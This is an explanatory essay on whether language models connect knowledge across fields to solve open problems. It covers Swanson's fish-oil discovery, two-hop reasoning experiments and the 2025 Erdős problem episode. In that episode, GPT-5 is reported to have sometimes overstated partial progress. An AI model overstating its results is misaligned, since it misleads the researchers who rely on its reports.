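# Do large language models combine knowledge from different fields to solve open problems?

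## What is the question, and what would count as a yes?

A large language model, or model for short, is a neural network that learns to predict text and then, through further training, learns to answer questions and carry out tasks. Its training text includes a large part of the world's published research, from number theory to dermatology, and no scientist has read that widely. Useful discoveries have often come from someone who knew two things that different specialists knew separately, so one would expect a model to be good at finding more of them. Researchers have disagreed since about 2023 about whether models do this, and whether the connections they find solve open problems (precisely stated questions with no known published answer). For most of that time the sceptics had the stronger case. In 2026 models proved a series of well-known conjectures, several with methods from a distant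 branch of mathematics, and the dispute shifted to how much those proofs depended on people and earlier papers.

The question is usually asked in the form Dwarkesh Patel gave it in 2023, when he interviewed Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, for the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. Patel said that models had memorised more or less everything people have written down, yet had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He argued that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see that a cure follows.

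Amodei mostly conceded the point. He thought "discovery" and "creativity" were slippery words, and he credited models with the ordinary creativity needed to write a sonnet in the style of Cormac McCarthy, but he agreed that they had made no big discoveries. He thought they were not yet skilled enough, and that scaling (training larger networks on more data with more computing power) would change this. He then raised the harder half of Patel's question himself: if models already know far more than people do, shouldn't that advantage have shown up even at a modest level of skill? "I don't really have an answer to that," he said. He guessed that discoveries would come first in biology, which rewards knowing a great many facts, whereas in physics one has to think and come up with a formula. But in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson* (2026), Patel interviewed the maker of the mathematics channel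 3Blue1Brown because AI had been moving fastest in mathematics.

Patel repeated his question in February 2025, and the economist Tyler Cowen reposted it in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question*. Cowen recalled quipping in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them", but he now found that less clear. He also relayed Patel's report that nobody had offered a good answer. That April, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast with the forecasters Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo had a chapter headed "Why LLMs aren't making discoveries", which presupposes that they aren't.

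Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, went further in February 2025. Patel had asked about connections; Wyeth held that models had produced no important insight of any kind. In his view they could solve problems they had never seen as long as standard methods were enough, and could not do novel research. That is a claim about what models are able to do as well as about their record so far. (Wyeth has since lost a bet on how fast models would improve, and has changed his forecasts accordingly.)

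### The argument behind the question

Much of this dispute depends on how training works. Software first cuts a huge collection of text into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. If $p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ is the probability it assigned to the actual next token, the training loss is the average of $-\log p$ over the whole text, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's weights, its billions of internal numbers, to lower this average. Nobody enters facts by hand, but predicting well what follows "two plus two equals" requires some arithmetic, and, in another of Amodei's examples, predicting well the end of a story in which Chuck removes an object while Mary isn't looking requires some grasp of what Mary believes. Developers then train the model further on sample answers and by reinforcement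 learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and an algorithm adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. After that the weights normally stay fixed, however many people use the model.

Patel's puzzle, set out as premises, runs like this:

1. A person who knew as much as a model does would notice connections that lead to discoveries.
2. Models have that knowledge.
3. Models have noticed no such connection.
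4. So models lack something that the person has.

Cowen's quip was an objection to premise 3. The writer Noah Carl also disputed that premise in his first reply to Patel, citing a study in which business students and an AI system both proposed new products. The AI produced 35 of the 40 best ideas. Carl later disowned this reply, and he was right to, because Patel plainly meant a scientific discovery, not a business idea that might never work. Premise 3 is the one that a single good example would refute, which is why both sides spend so much effort on examples. But one example would not resolve the puzzle, because the well-read person of premise 1 would presumably find connections all the time, so it also matters how often models succeed. The mathematician Terence Tao made this point about AI's results in mathematics in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), describing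 "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

Premise 2 depends on what "have" means. A model may state a fact correctly when asked but fail to bring it up while working on something else. It then has the knowledge in a weaker sense than the argument needs.

No known person fits the description in premise 1. Amodei's answer also weakens the premise slightly, because he supposed that a discovery takes both the knowledge and a fairly high level of skill at combining it. If so, a person with a perfect memory and average judgement might do no better than the models of 2023.

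Most people who replied to Patel accepted the whole argument and tried to identify what the models lack. The most popular reply, according to Carl, came from Eric Michaud, a graduate student at MIT. Michaud suspected that the algorithms behind higher cognition may not be the best way to lower next-token loss on human text, so training would not favor them. In *LLM Daydreaming*, the essayist Gwern blamed frozen weights, which keep a model from learning from its own attempts, and the lack of anything like the idle background thinking that seems to produce people's sudden ideas.

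These diagnoses lead to different predictions. If models only lacked skill, bigger and better-trained models of the same general design would start to make connections. If the training objective or the frozen weights prevented this, models would not make connections until somebody changed the design. Success in 2026 counts against the claim that models could never do it, but does not clearly show which diagnosis from 2023 was right, because developers have since both enlarged the models and used much more reinforcement learning.

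### Why expect unread connections at all?

The argument assumes that the literature contains connections no one has noticed. The standard evidence comes from Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, who in 1986 named the phenomenon "undiscovered public knowledge". Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) trace it to specialisation in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*. As science grows, fields split, which keeps the literature each researcher faces roughly manageable. But no one is responsible for reading across pairs of fields, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of fields. A thousand specialties make 499,500 pairs, and two thousand make 1,999,000.

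Swanson looked for two sets of articles that were complementary and noninteractive. Two sets are complementary if one connects A with B and the other connects B with C, so that a reader of both could suspect a link between A and C. They are noninteractive if neither set cites the other and no article cites the two together. When both conditions hold, there is a fair chance that nobody has drawn the inference, or at least published it.

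Swanson's first case concerned Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the small arteries of the fingers and toes close up, reducing blood flow. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later search tool, describes the steps he took. He began with the literature on Raynaud's (C), where he found a few reports that patients' blood was unusually viscous and their red cells unusually stiff. He then searched for articles on those blood properties (B) whose titles did not mention Raynaud's. Among these were studies in which dietary fish oil (A) made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* adds that platelets clump together more than usual in Raynaud's patients, and that a fatty acid in fish oil reduces clumping. In *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, Swanson (1987) analyzed 25 articles on fish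 oil and blood alongside 34 on blood and Raynaud's. Together, they suggested that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients, which no published article had proposed.

An inference of this form can easily fail. If thick blood were a by-product of the disease rather than one of its causes, thinning it would not help patients' fingers. Swanson and Smalheiser accept this and treat the method as a way to find associations worth testing.

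The test came soon, in DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989), *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*. They gave 32 patients twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, without patients or doctors knowing which, and timed how long cold took to bring on an attack. After six weeks, the median time in the fish-oil group had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes. Among patients with the primary form, which has no underlying disease, the researchers could no longer provoke an attack in five of the eleven who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients with the secondary form did not benefit. Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, presented the trial as support for his method.

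This support is modest, because the trial was small and its main results only just reached statistical significance ($p = 0.04$ and $p = 0.05$). In *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, Wren (2004) looked for later work on fish oil and Raynaud's and found five papers. Three were about text mining, one was the trial, and the last reported no significant effect in patients whose Raynaud's came with a particular blood disorder. *Cold responses and hormonal echoes*, a 2025 medical review, still cites the same 1989 trial for the benefit of fish oil. The discovery has therefore not led to much in medicine, but it does show that two bodies of published work can jointly imply an obvious conclusion for years without anyone publishing it. Swanson's second case gained more support. He found eleven indirect links between magnesium deficiency and migraine,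 and by 1996 more than a dozen research groups had reported either low magnesium in migraine patients or some improvement when patients took it.

It is unclear how much of this came from the method and how much from Swanson himself. Some Are Useful's *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* points out that he had both Raynaud's and migraines, and argues that he mostly used the literature to support hunches he already had. Wren built a network of 112,805 biomedical terms (genes, drugs, diseases and so on) from nearly 13 million article records, joined any two that appeared in the same record, and ranked the terms that shared neighbours with Raynaud's. Fish oil came 1,025th when he counted shared neighbours and 1,512th when he weighted them by how informative they were. Because almost everything in medicine connects to almost everything else through some intermediate term, generating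 candidates is trivial, and the hard part is seeing which one deserves a second look.

Swanson and Smalheiser knew this. Their program, ARROWSMITH, listed the words that two sets of article titles shared, after dropping about 5,000 uninformative ones, and left the judgement to a person with a good deal of subject knowledge. Later systems relied on fixed medical vocabularies, and *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (2025) lists their difficulty with ordinary prose among the field's main limitations. A language model can process ordinary prose and give some indication of whether a proposed link makes sense. That made the silence Patel complained of even stranger, because models seemed to supply the judgement that older tools had left to people.

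### Four grades of result

The term "new connection" is too broad to settle the question. Results depend on published work to different degrees, so it helps to separate them into four grades. Human mathematicians have produced results in every grade many times.

Retrieval means finding an answer that somebody has already published. In 2019, three neutrino physicists came across a formula that gives the sizes of the entries of a matrix's eigenvectors (the directions that the matrix only stretches) from eigenvalues (the amounts of stretching) alone. They wrote to the mathematician Terence Tao, who had not seen it before and sent back proofs. After the story became public, readers found the same formula in several older papers, the earliest from the nineteenth century. Finding those papers was useful retrieval. A model that finds a forgotten proof is also retrieving, even if everyone working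 on the problem believed it was open.

Recombination within a field means solving a problem with methods that specialists on that problem already use. A major example is Yitang Zhang's 2013 theorem that infinitely many pairs of primes lie less than 70 million apart. In 2005, Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım had shown that some finite bound would follow if the primes were spread among arithmetic progressions slightly more evenly than anyone could prove. Zhang proved a restricted version of the missing estimate, building on techniques that number theorists had developed for such estimates in the 1980s. His proof also uses a bound on certain sums of complex numbers that rests on a deep theorem of Pierre Deligne's in algebraic geometry, but analytic number theorists had been using bounds of that kind for decades. The grades measure how far apart the combined ideas were, and are a poor guide to how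 hard or important the result was.

Cross-field transfer means solving a problem in one field with a known method from another, one that the problem's specialists had not successfully applied. The usual example is Zeev Dvir's 2008 proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture. A finite field $F$ is a number system with only $q$ numbers, in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. A Kakeya set is a set of points in $F^n$ that contains a whole line in every direction. In 1999 Thomas Wolff asked whether such a set must fill at least some fraction of the space that may depend on $n$ but not on $q$. Harmonic analysts, who cared about the question because of a related one in ordinary space, had got partial answers by counting how lines intersect. Dvir, a computer scientist, instead used polynomials in a way familiar from the theory of error-correcting codes. With a small improvement by Noga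 Alon and Terence Tao, the proof fits in a paragraph.

A polynomial of degree at most $q-1$ in $n$ variables has $\binom{q+n-1}{n}$ coefficients. Suppose $K$ has fewer points than that. Requiring the polynomial to vanish at a point puts one linear equation on its coefficients, so there are fewer equations than unknowns, and some nonzero polynomial $P$ vanishes on all of $K$. Let $d$ be the degree of $P$, and let $P_d$ be the sum of its terms of degree $d$. For any direction $y$, $K$ contains a line $x + ty$, so $P(x+ty)$ is zero at all $q$ values of $t$. As a polynomial in $t$, it has degree at most $q-1$, and a nonzero polynomial can't have more roots than its degree, so all its coefficients are zero. The coefficient of $t^d$ is $P_d(y)$, so $P_d$ vanishes in every direction, and therefore on all of $F^n$. But a polynomial of degree below $q$ that vanishes everywhere must be the zero polynomial,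 and $P_d$ is nonzero by definition. This contradiction shows that $K$ has at least $\binom{q+n-1}{n}$ points, which is at least $q^n/n!$.

Every step of Dvir's proof is undergraduate algebra, but nobody had thought to try it on this problem. That is why people cite the proof as an example of what a widely read machine ought to be good at.

A new concept is a definition, object or theory that the earlier literature does not contain. Around 1830 Évariste Galois wanted to know which polynomial equations can be solved by a formula built from arithmetic and roots. He attached to each equation a group, the collection of rearrangements of its solutions that preserve every algebraic relation among them, and showed that the group's structure determines whether such a formula exists. Lagrange had studied rearrangements of solutions sixty years before, and philosophers of creativity disagree about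 what counts as new. But nobody could have taken Galois's criterion from another field, because no field had it. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* makes a similar distinction for AI. It treats recognizing an unexpected connection between subjects as creative in its own right, but different from developing a substantial new conceptual framework, which no AI had done when the essay appeared.

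A yes to Patel's question requires at least transfer between two literatures, as in his imagined medical cure or Swanson's fish oil. Retrieval is not enough. Recombination within a field would refute Wyeth if the result mattered, but it would not resolve Patel's puzzle, because a specialist who had read nothing outside the specialty could have done the same. A new concept would be more than he asked for. In each case, the answer must also be correct and the problem must have been open. The connecting idea must also have come from the model rather than the person writing the prompt, and this condition causes the most trouble.

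### What the evidence consists of

A model's reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought, can help show where an idea came from. The trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The model generates each token using everything it has written so far, so it can try a method, run into a contradiction, and go back. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has made traces long and, on hard mathematics, useful. Traces are the closest thing to a record of how a model reached its answer, but they are incomplete. Companies often publish only a summary, and even a full trace may not record all of the computation that led to the answer. An idea may appear in the trace with no sign of whether the model partly recalled it from a paper.

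An agent is a model that uses tools over many steps. The model writes an instruction, such as a literature search or a program to run. Ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next instruction. This can go on for hours, and some agents hand parts of a job to copies of themselves. An agent that can search the literature doesn't have to rely on memory, which helps it find connections but also makes it harder to rule out that it retrieved an existing answer.

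The proof must also be correct. Models can write long proofs that look right but contain an error deep inside, and a feature in Nature reports that models employed as checkers still miss many mistakes and flag some that aren't there. It is safer to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The translation states the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a fully precise form, and a small core program, the kernel, confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If the check succeeds, the theorem as written is true given the axioms, barring a bug in the kernel, no matter who or what wrote the proof. *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* (Burtsev, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that software of this kind now catches errors that would once have taken people months to find.

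Lean checks the proof of a statement as written, but it cannot check whether that statement matches the one mathematicians had in mind, and the two can differ in unexpected places. In Lean's natural numbers, for instance, $2 - 3$ equals $0$, because every subtraction must have a value and there are no negative numbers. A careless formal statement can therefore be true only because of a convention like this. Someone who understands the problem has to read the statement and its definitions, but not the proof, which may run to many thousands of lines. The check also doesn't test for novelty. A Lean version of Dvir's argument would pass whether its author had thought of using polynomials or copied the idea from his paper.

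## Why might a model know two facts and fail to connect them?

Patel's puzzle rests on the assumption that a model that can state two facts can also combine them. Since 2023 researchers have tested this with questions far easier than any open problem, and the models of the time often failed. The standard question asks in which city A's spouse was born, which a model can answer by combining the facts that A is married to B and that B was born in C. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) used invented people so that no model could have seen the answer. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. Whether a model can name the city where Russ's spouse was born depends heavily on whether it may write anything before answering.

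### One pass or written steps

Nearly all language models are transformers, which are networks made of many layers. To choose one token, the software runs the whole prompt through the layers once, in order, which is called a forward pass. Each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that each layer updates using its own weights and information from the hidden states of earlier tokens. The last layer's output becomes the probabilities for the next token. Earlier research suggests that a given fact is stored mostly in the weights of a few neighbouring layers.

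Suppose the model must name the city immediately. The lower layers must turn "Russ's spouse" into a hidden state that represents Hay, whom researchers call the bridge entity. Higher layers then use that state to look up where Hay was born. If Hay's birthplace is stored in layer 10 but the model doesn't identify the spouse until layer 20, the second lookup can't happen, because the computation never returns to earlier layers.

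When the model writes out its reasoning before answering, it can write "Russ is married to Hay", and the word "Hay" becomes part of its input. On the next pass, that word enters at the bottom layer, so the model only has to answer a one-step question about Hay. A trace of a thousand tokens takes a thousand passes through the layers, and each pass can use what the earlier ones produced.

Some theory also supports this difference. Balesni and colleagues cite proofs that a transformer without written steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that fixed-depth circuits can solve, and that writing steps enlarges the class. It is unclear how much this limit matters for a model with more than a hundred layers, and looking up two facts is far below it. A transformer could in principle do both lookups in one pass, but training may not have taught it to.

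### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

The earliest of these failures involves only one fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further on a small set of texts) on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. They wrote 30 facts with the description before the name and 30 with the name first, each in 30 paraphrases. For facts trained with the description first, the largest version gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked questions such as who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When the question reversed the order used in training, it was right at most 0.1% of the time, and it gave the correct name no more probability than a random one. GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but given the parent it named the celebrity in only 33%, even with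 ten attempts at each question.

The failure disappears when the sentence is in the prompt, so the models could reverse a statement they were shown. They had trouble recalling the fact when given only its second half. Discovery can require this kind of recall. Swanson started from thick blood and needed something that thins it, but a paper on fish oil is likely to mention the oil before its effect.

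The reversal curse depends on how developers train a model. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that Llama, which learns by predicting the next token, scored 0% on one reversal task, while GLM, which has a different training objective, scored about 80%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on ordinary text and the same text backwards, with names left intact. This greatly improved the models' answers to reversed questions.

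In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) examined hidden states inside three sizes of Llama 2. They used 45,595 prompts that require two facts, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They first tested whether mentioning the song, rather than another, strengthened the internal signal for its singer, Stevie Wonder. It did in about 70% of cases. They then strengthened that signal artificially, and in 60% of cases the model's answer moved closer to the one it gives when the prompt names the singer. Both happened in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. Larger models were better at identifying the singer but no better at using that information to answer. Results varied widely by question type, and for up to 23% of types, both steps worked more than 80% of the time.

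A model may have already read the combined answer to a question about famous people, so Balesni and colleagues invented their facts. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on 693 invented triples like that of Russ, Hay and Showing. For 450 of these, the training data also included the two-step question with its answer, so that the models could learn to combine the facts. On two-step questions about the other 243, the models did well when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they scored no better than chance, even though they could recall the single facts. This failure is known as the "two-hop curse". Trying to force the first fact into lower layers and the second into higher ones did not fix it, nor did rewarding the model for representing the spouse in its intermediate layers.

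The same team then found two exceptions. Models could answer some of the questions when both facts had appeared in one training document or in the prompt. They could also sometimes combine an invented fact with one from their original training. For example, after learning only that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, a model might correctly name the creator of that person's favourite language. Accuracy on such questions averaged about 20%, and the models can't have memorised the answers because the people didn't exist. The first exception will rarely help with discovery, because facts that nobody has connected rarely appear in the same document. The models were therefore weakest at the combinations Patel had in mind.

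A fourth experiment seems to show the opposite. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and places with labels such as "City 50337". No single distance identified the place, and the researchers used only cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. Afterwards the model could often say, without writing out any steps, that City 50337 was Paris, and answer questions about its country and food. In other tasks, models worked out a coin's bias from individual flips, or a function's rule from pairs of inputs and outputs. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups these results with a later one in which models inferred what behaviour their training was teaching them.

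The two sets of findings are compatible. The model had 5,045 training examples for each hidden place, all pushing its weights towards a city it already knew well, whereas a discovery like Swanson's may rest on a few sentences and produce a result nobody has named. Even with these advantages, performance was unreliable, particularly when smaller models had to learn complicated structures.

### Which limits have lasted?

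Work on small models has mostly confirmed the two-hop curse. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models answered 97% of questions about single facts, but only about 1% of those that needed two, such as when somebody's closest friend was born. When the researchers added training text that combined facts about some of the people, accuracy on new two-step questions about those people rose as high as 76%, but it stayed at 1–2% for everyone else. Oddly, the added text helped a great deal when it left the friend unnamed, but text that named the friend had no effect by itself. The models seem to have learned something about particular people rather than a general method of combining facts. The models were small, with at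 most 774 million weights.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, based on an eight-layer model trained on artificial symbols instead of sentences. Their model could combine two facts only if the second had already served as the second step of some other chain in training. When a model learns that Hay was born in Showing as a separate fact, its lower layers find "Showing" and its upper layers only convert that into output. The upper layers are therefore never trained to look something up from a hidden state, which a two-step question requires. Zhang and colleagues then made the upper and lower halves of the stack share weights and ran the hidden states through twice, a design called a looped transformer. With this change, the model succeeded on the combinations it had failed before.

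Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, attributes part of the failure to fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that a woman is now a citizen of Japan. The model can repeat this, but when someone asks for the head of state of her country, the hidden state for "her country" still resembles the old country at the layers where the model looks up the head of state. Shi added a training term that pulls this hidden state towards the one the model has when it processes the word "Japan" in a neutral sentence. Accuracy on such questions rose from 0.30 to 0.71 in one seven-billion-parameter model. The same model scored 0.54 on equivalent questions about facts from its original training. The fine-tuning experiments therefore probably understated models' ability to combine knowledge, although 0.54 is still low for questions that require combining only two facts.

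The largest models have improved a lot. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, built questions from facts that have no reason to appear together, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. With no written steps, GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-step questions right, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. On three steps the scores were 3.9% and 34%, and on four every model was at or near chance. (Greenblatt couldn't fully rule out that Gemini was sometimes reasoning out of sight.)

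By September 2026, four steps were also possible. Rohan Subramani made up 24 puzzles and compared two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra, with written reasoning switched off. One family of puzzles asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is identified as the namesake of a capital city's airport, and the question can vary in how directly it identifies the capital.

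| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

This test was informal, with 20 or 50 attempts at each question. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps, against two or three for Sol, and suspects that a looped design is responsible. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, also discusses rumours of such a design. OpenAI instead credited the model's greater intelligence, but Subramani reasonably objects that this is not a mechanism.

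Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses 43 benchmarks to estimate the longest task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete without writing out its reasoning. Earlier models managed tasks of two or three minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the newer model can probably complete tasks of 15 to 40 minutes half the time, though many of the benchmarks had become too easy to give a precise figure.

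Models can now combine two separately learned facts without writing out the steps. Accuracy without writing still falls quickly as steps accumulate, and a research proof may have hundreds. But researchers normally let a model write out its reasoning, which makes this limit matter much less.

### Half a trillion pairs

A two-step question is easy in one important respect: it specifies which facts to combine. Somebody looking for an unnoticed connection has no such help. A million concepts form

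$$\binom{10^6}{2} = \frac{10^6\,(10^6-1)}{2} \approx 5\times 10^{11}$$

pairs, and nearly all of them are worthless. If a model wrote a thousand tokens about each, it would write $5\times10^{14}$ tokens. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, that would cost 500 million dollars, and a thousand tokens is rarely enough to tell whether an idea works.

Filtering is an even bigger problem. Suppose one pair in a billion is valuable, or 500 in all. A critic that accepted all 500, and only one in a thousand of the worthless pairs, would still accept 500 million bad ideas along with the good ones. For half the accepted ideas to be good, it could accept only about one worthless pair in a billion.

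So a connection needs something to bring the two ideas together, time to work out what follows from them, and a very good filter. An open problem does much to bring the ideas together, because it fixes one of them and leaves a million candidates for the other, instead of half a trillion possible pairs. This partly supports Cowen's quip that nobody had asked the models. A model that never makes a connection unprompted may well find one when somebody poses the right problem, so its failure to do so unprompted is weak evidence that it can't.

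Gwern wanted models to search for connections without being asked. In the "daydreaming" proposal, software picks two items at random from a store of facts and ideas. A model then looks for a link between them, such as an analogy or a problem that both solve in different fields. A second prompt has a model score the result from one to ten for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Anything that scores well goes back into the store, and developers can also train the model on it. The loop then repeats. The proposal relies on ideas being easier to judge than to invent, much as a pun is easier to laugh at than to make.

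A million concepts also form about $1.7\times10^{17}$ triples, but Gwern thinks a search can mostly ignore them. Once a good pair is stored as a single idea, the software can combine it with a third concept. Each success therefore creates new pairs to try, so the search need not run out of them.

Based on the human brain, Gwern guesses that daydreaming might cost up to 20 times as much as the useful work it accompanies, and that a good system for language models could cost even more. Few customers would pay 20 times more for an occasional insight, but Gwern expects that researchers and AI companies would, because a company could train smaller, cheaper models on the results. Competitors often copy a model by training on its answers, but they would struggle to copy these ideas without knowing what to ask about.

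The figure of 20 is very uncertain because nobody knows how many combinations a brain tries. Choosing only related concepts would save money, but Gwern concedes that the most distant pairs may be the ones that matter. I think the critic is the weakest part of the scheme. Gwern calls the search "dangerously self-adversarial" because, with enough attempts, a model will produce bad ideas that get high scores from the critic. Retraining would then teach the model the critic's mistakes. Scoring ideas for novelty and coherence also produces far more than one error in a billion.

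Daydreaming also turned out not to be necessary for the proofs of 2026. Those were answers to conjectures that people had already posed.

### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Of the five changes that made models better at working on a given problem, long reasoning traces have the effect that is easiest to isolate, because the same model can answer with and without them. In the experiment with Russ and Hay, the models went from chance to high accuracy when they were allowed to write steps, with the same weights and facts. Part of the benefit of extra tokens is extra computation. Greenblatt put the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, which adds passes through the network but no information, and Gemini 3 Pro's score on two-step questions rose from 46% to 60%. Written steps also help by storing intermediate results.

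A model that can write out its reasoning may still write steps that don't help. Ordinary training favours text that resembles what people write, and people seldom publish their false starts. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers favours whatever leads to a correct answer, including backtracking or trying a theorem from another subject. Balesni and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2024 finding that this kind of training, even when it rewarded only the outcome, improved models' use of written reasoning and produced record results on several benchmarks. Those benchmarks had known answers, so the finding doesn't establish how much the training helps with open problems. The effect of the training is also hard to separate from the effect of longer written reasoning, because both changes were introduced together.

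Literature search can supply facts that a model has never learned or can't recall from the direction it needs. An agent that finds two papers puts both in its prompt, where the reversal curse disappears and combining facts is easier. But a search also returns a lot of irrelevant text. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that models guessed at random when the prompt contained distracting premises. Newer models do better, at least in simple cases. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 complete tables of facts, most of them irrelevant to the question. When the prompt repeated the question and tables, the model answered every two-step and three-step question correctly, and more than 75% of those with four steps. These tests measure how well a model uses text in its prompt, not whether an agent would have thought to look for that text.

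Running many attempts in parallel makes up for a low success rate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.001$, a thousand independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and five thousand give more than 99%. Real attempts are not independent, because copies of one model tend to miss the same things, and no number of attempts helps if $p$ is zero. Greenblatt asked models for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Without writing out intermediate steps, Opus 4.5 got this wrong all 128 times, while Gemini 3 Pro was right 80% of the time. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern when several models work together,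 with accuracy rising by up to 46.7 percentage points for the more capable models and not at all for the weaker ones.

Making many attempts helps only if something can pick out the good one, and an August 2026 run on the Riemann zeta function went through about 650 ideas that failed. Automatic checking provides this filter, which daydreaming lacks. Lean almost never accepts a wrong proof, so people do not have to read thousands of failures. It is hard to measure how much checking contributes on its own, because developers use the same kind of check to reward models in training and to sort their attempts afterwards. Checking also works only where a computer can recognise a correct answer, whereas Swanson's idea about fish oil needed a clinical trial to test it.

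## Why did early claims of AI discovery fail?

The best-known early claims failed because somebody had already published the answer. The proofs were often correct, so checking them in Lean would not have shown that the results were already known. Most of these cases involve questions posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996 and left over a thousand open questions scattered through more than 1,500 papers. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting the questions on a website that marks each one as open or solved.

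### Ten solutions that already existed

On 12 October 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search". He wrote that it had "solved" Erdős problem 339 by finding that somebody had solved it twenty years earlier. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) describes what followed this modest claim. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, followed up with ten problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten Erdős problems that nobody had solved before, and had made progress on eleven more. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had only found papers that he didn't know about. Weil deleted his post. Bubeck had known what the model had done, but The Decoder points out that he too had used the ambiguous phrase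 "found solutions".

The misunderstanding came from the word "open". On Bloom's website, it meant only that he didn't know of a paper that solved the problem, as he explained in a reply that Smithsonian Magazine quotes. At the end of October 2025, the site listed 1,105 problems and marked 685 as open, far more than one person could research thoroughly. Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, ran the searches and described them a month later in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025). They took "open" to mean that at least one professional mathematician had looked online for a solution and failed to find one. As a graduate student, Sawhney had spent time on problem 490 before he came across a paper that solved it, unhelpfully titled "On a problem of P. Erdős".

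Sawhney and Sellke gave GPT-5 a link to each problem, or a screenshot, and told it to search for a solution even though the website listed none. They saw no invented references, though the model sometimes overstated partial progress. The papers it found had been hard to locate for different reasons. Erdős and Ronald Graham had posed problem 339 in a 100-page paper that about 700 later works cite, and any of those might have contained the answer. The solution to problem 1043 was a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German.

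Problem 515 comes closest to the kind of connection Patel had in mind. The problem is whether, for certain functions $f$ of a complex variable, there is always a path to infinity along which the integral of $|f|^{-\lambda}$ is finite for every positive $\lambda$. A 1984 paper had proved a more general theorem about subharmonic functions, which include $\log|f|$. It mentioned neither Erdős nor his problem, and a search for the integral would probably have missed it. GPT-5 recognised that the theorem applied, but a 256-page survey had already noted the link on page 27, so this was retrieval too.

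Such searches are useful even though they discover nothing, because they spare mathematicians from working on questions that somebody has already answered. They can also find relevant work that a keyword search misses because it uses different vocabulary. Igor Pak of UCLA told Quanta Magazine that ChatGPT was "fantastic" at finding connections that Google Scholar can't. Bloom, Terence Tao and others also began to post failed searches on the website as weak evidence that a problem really was open.

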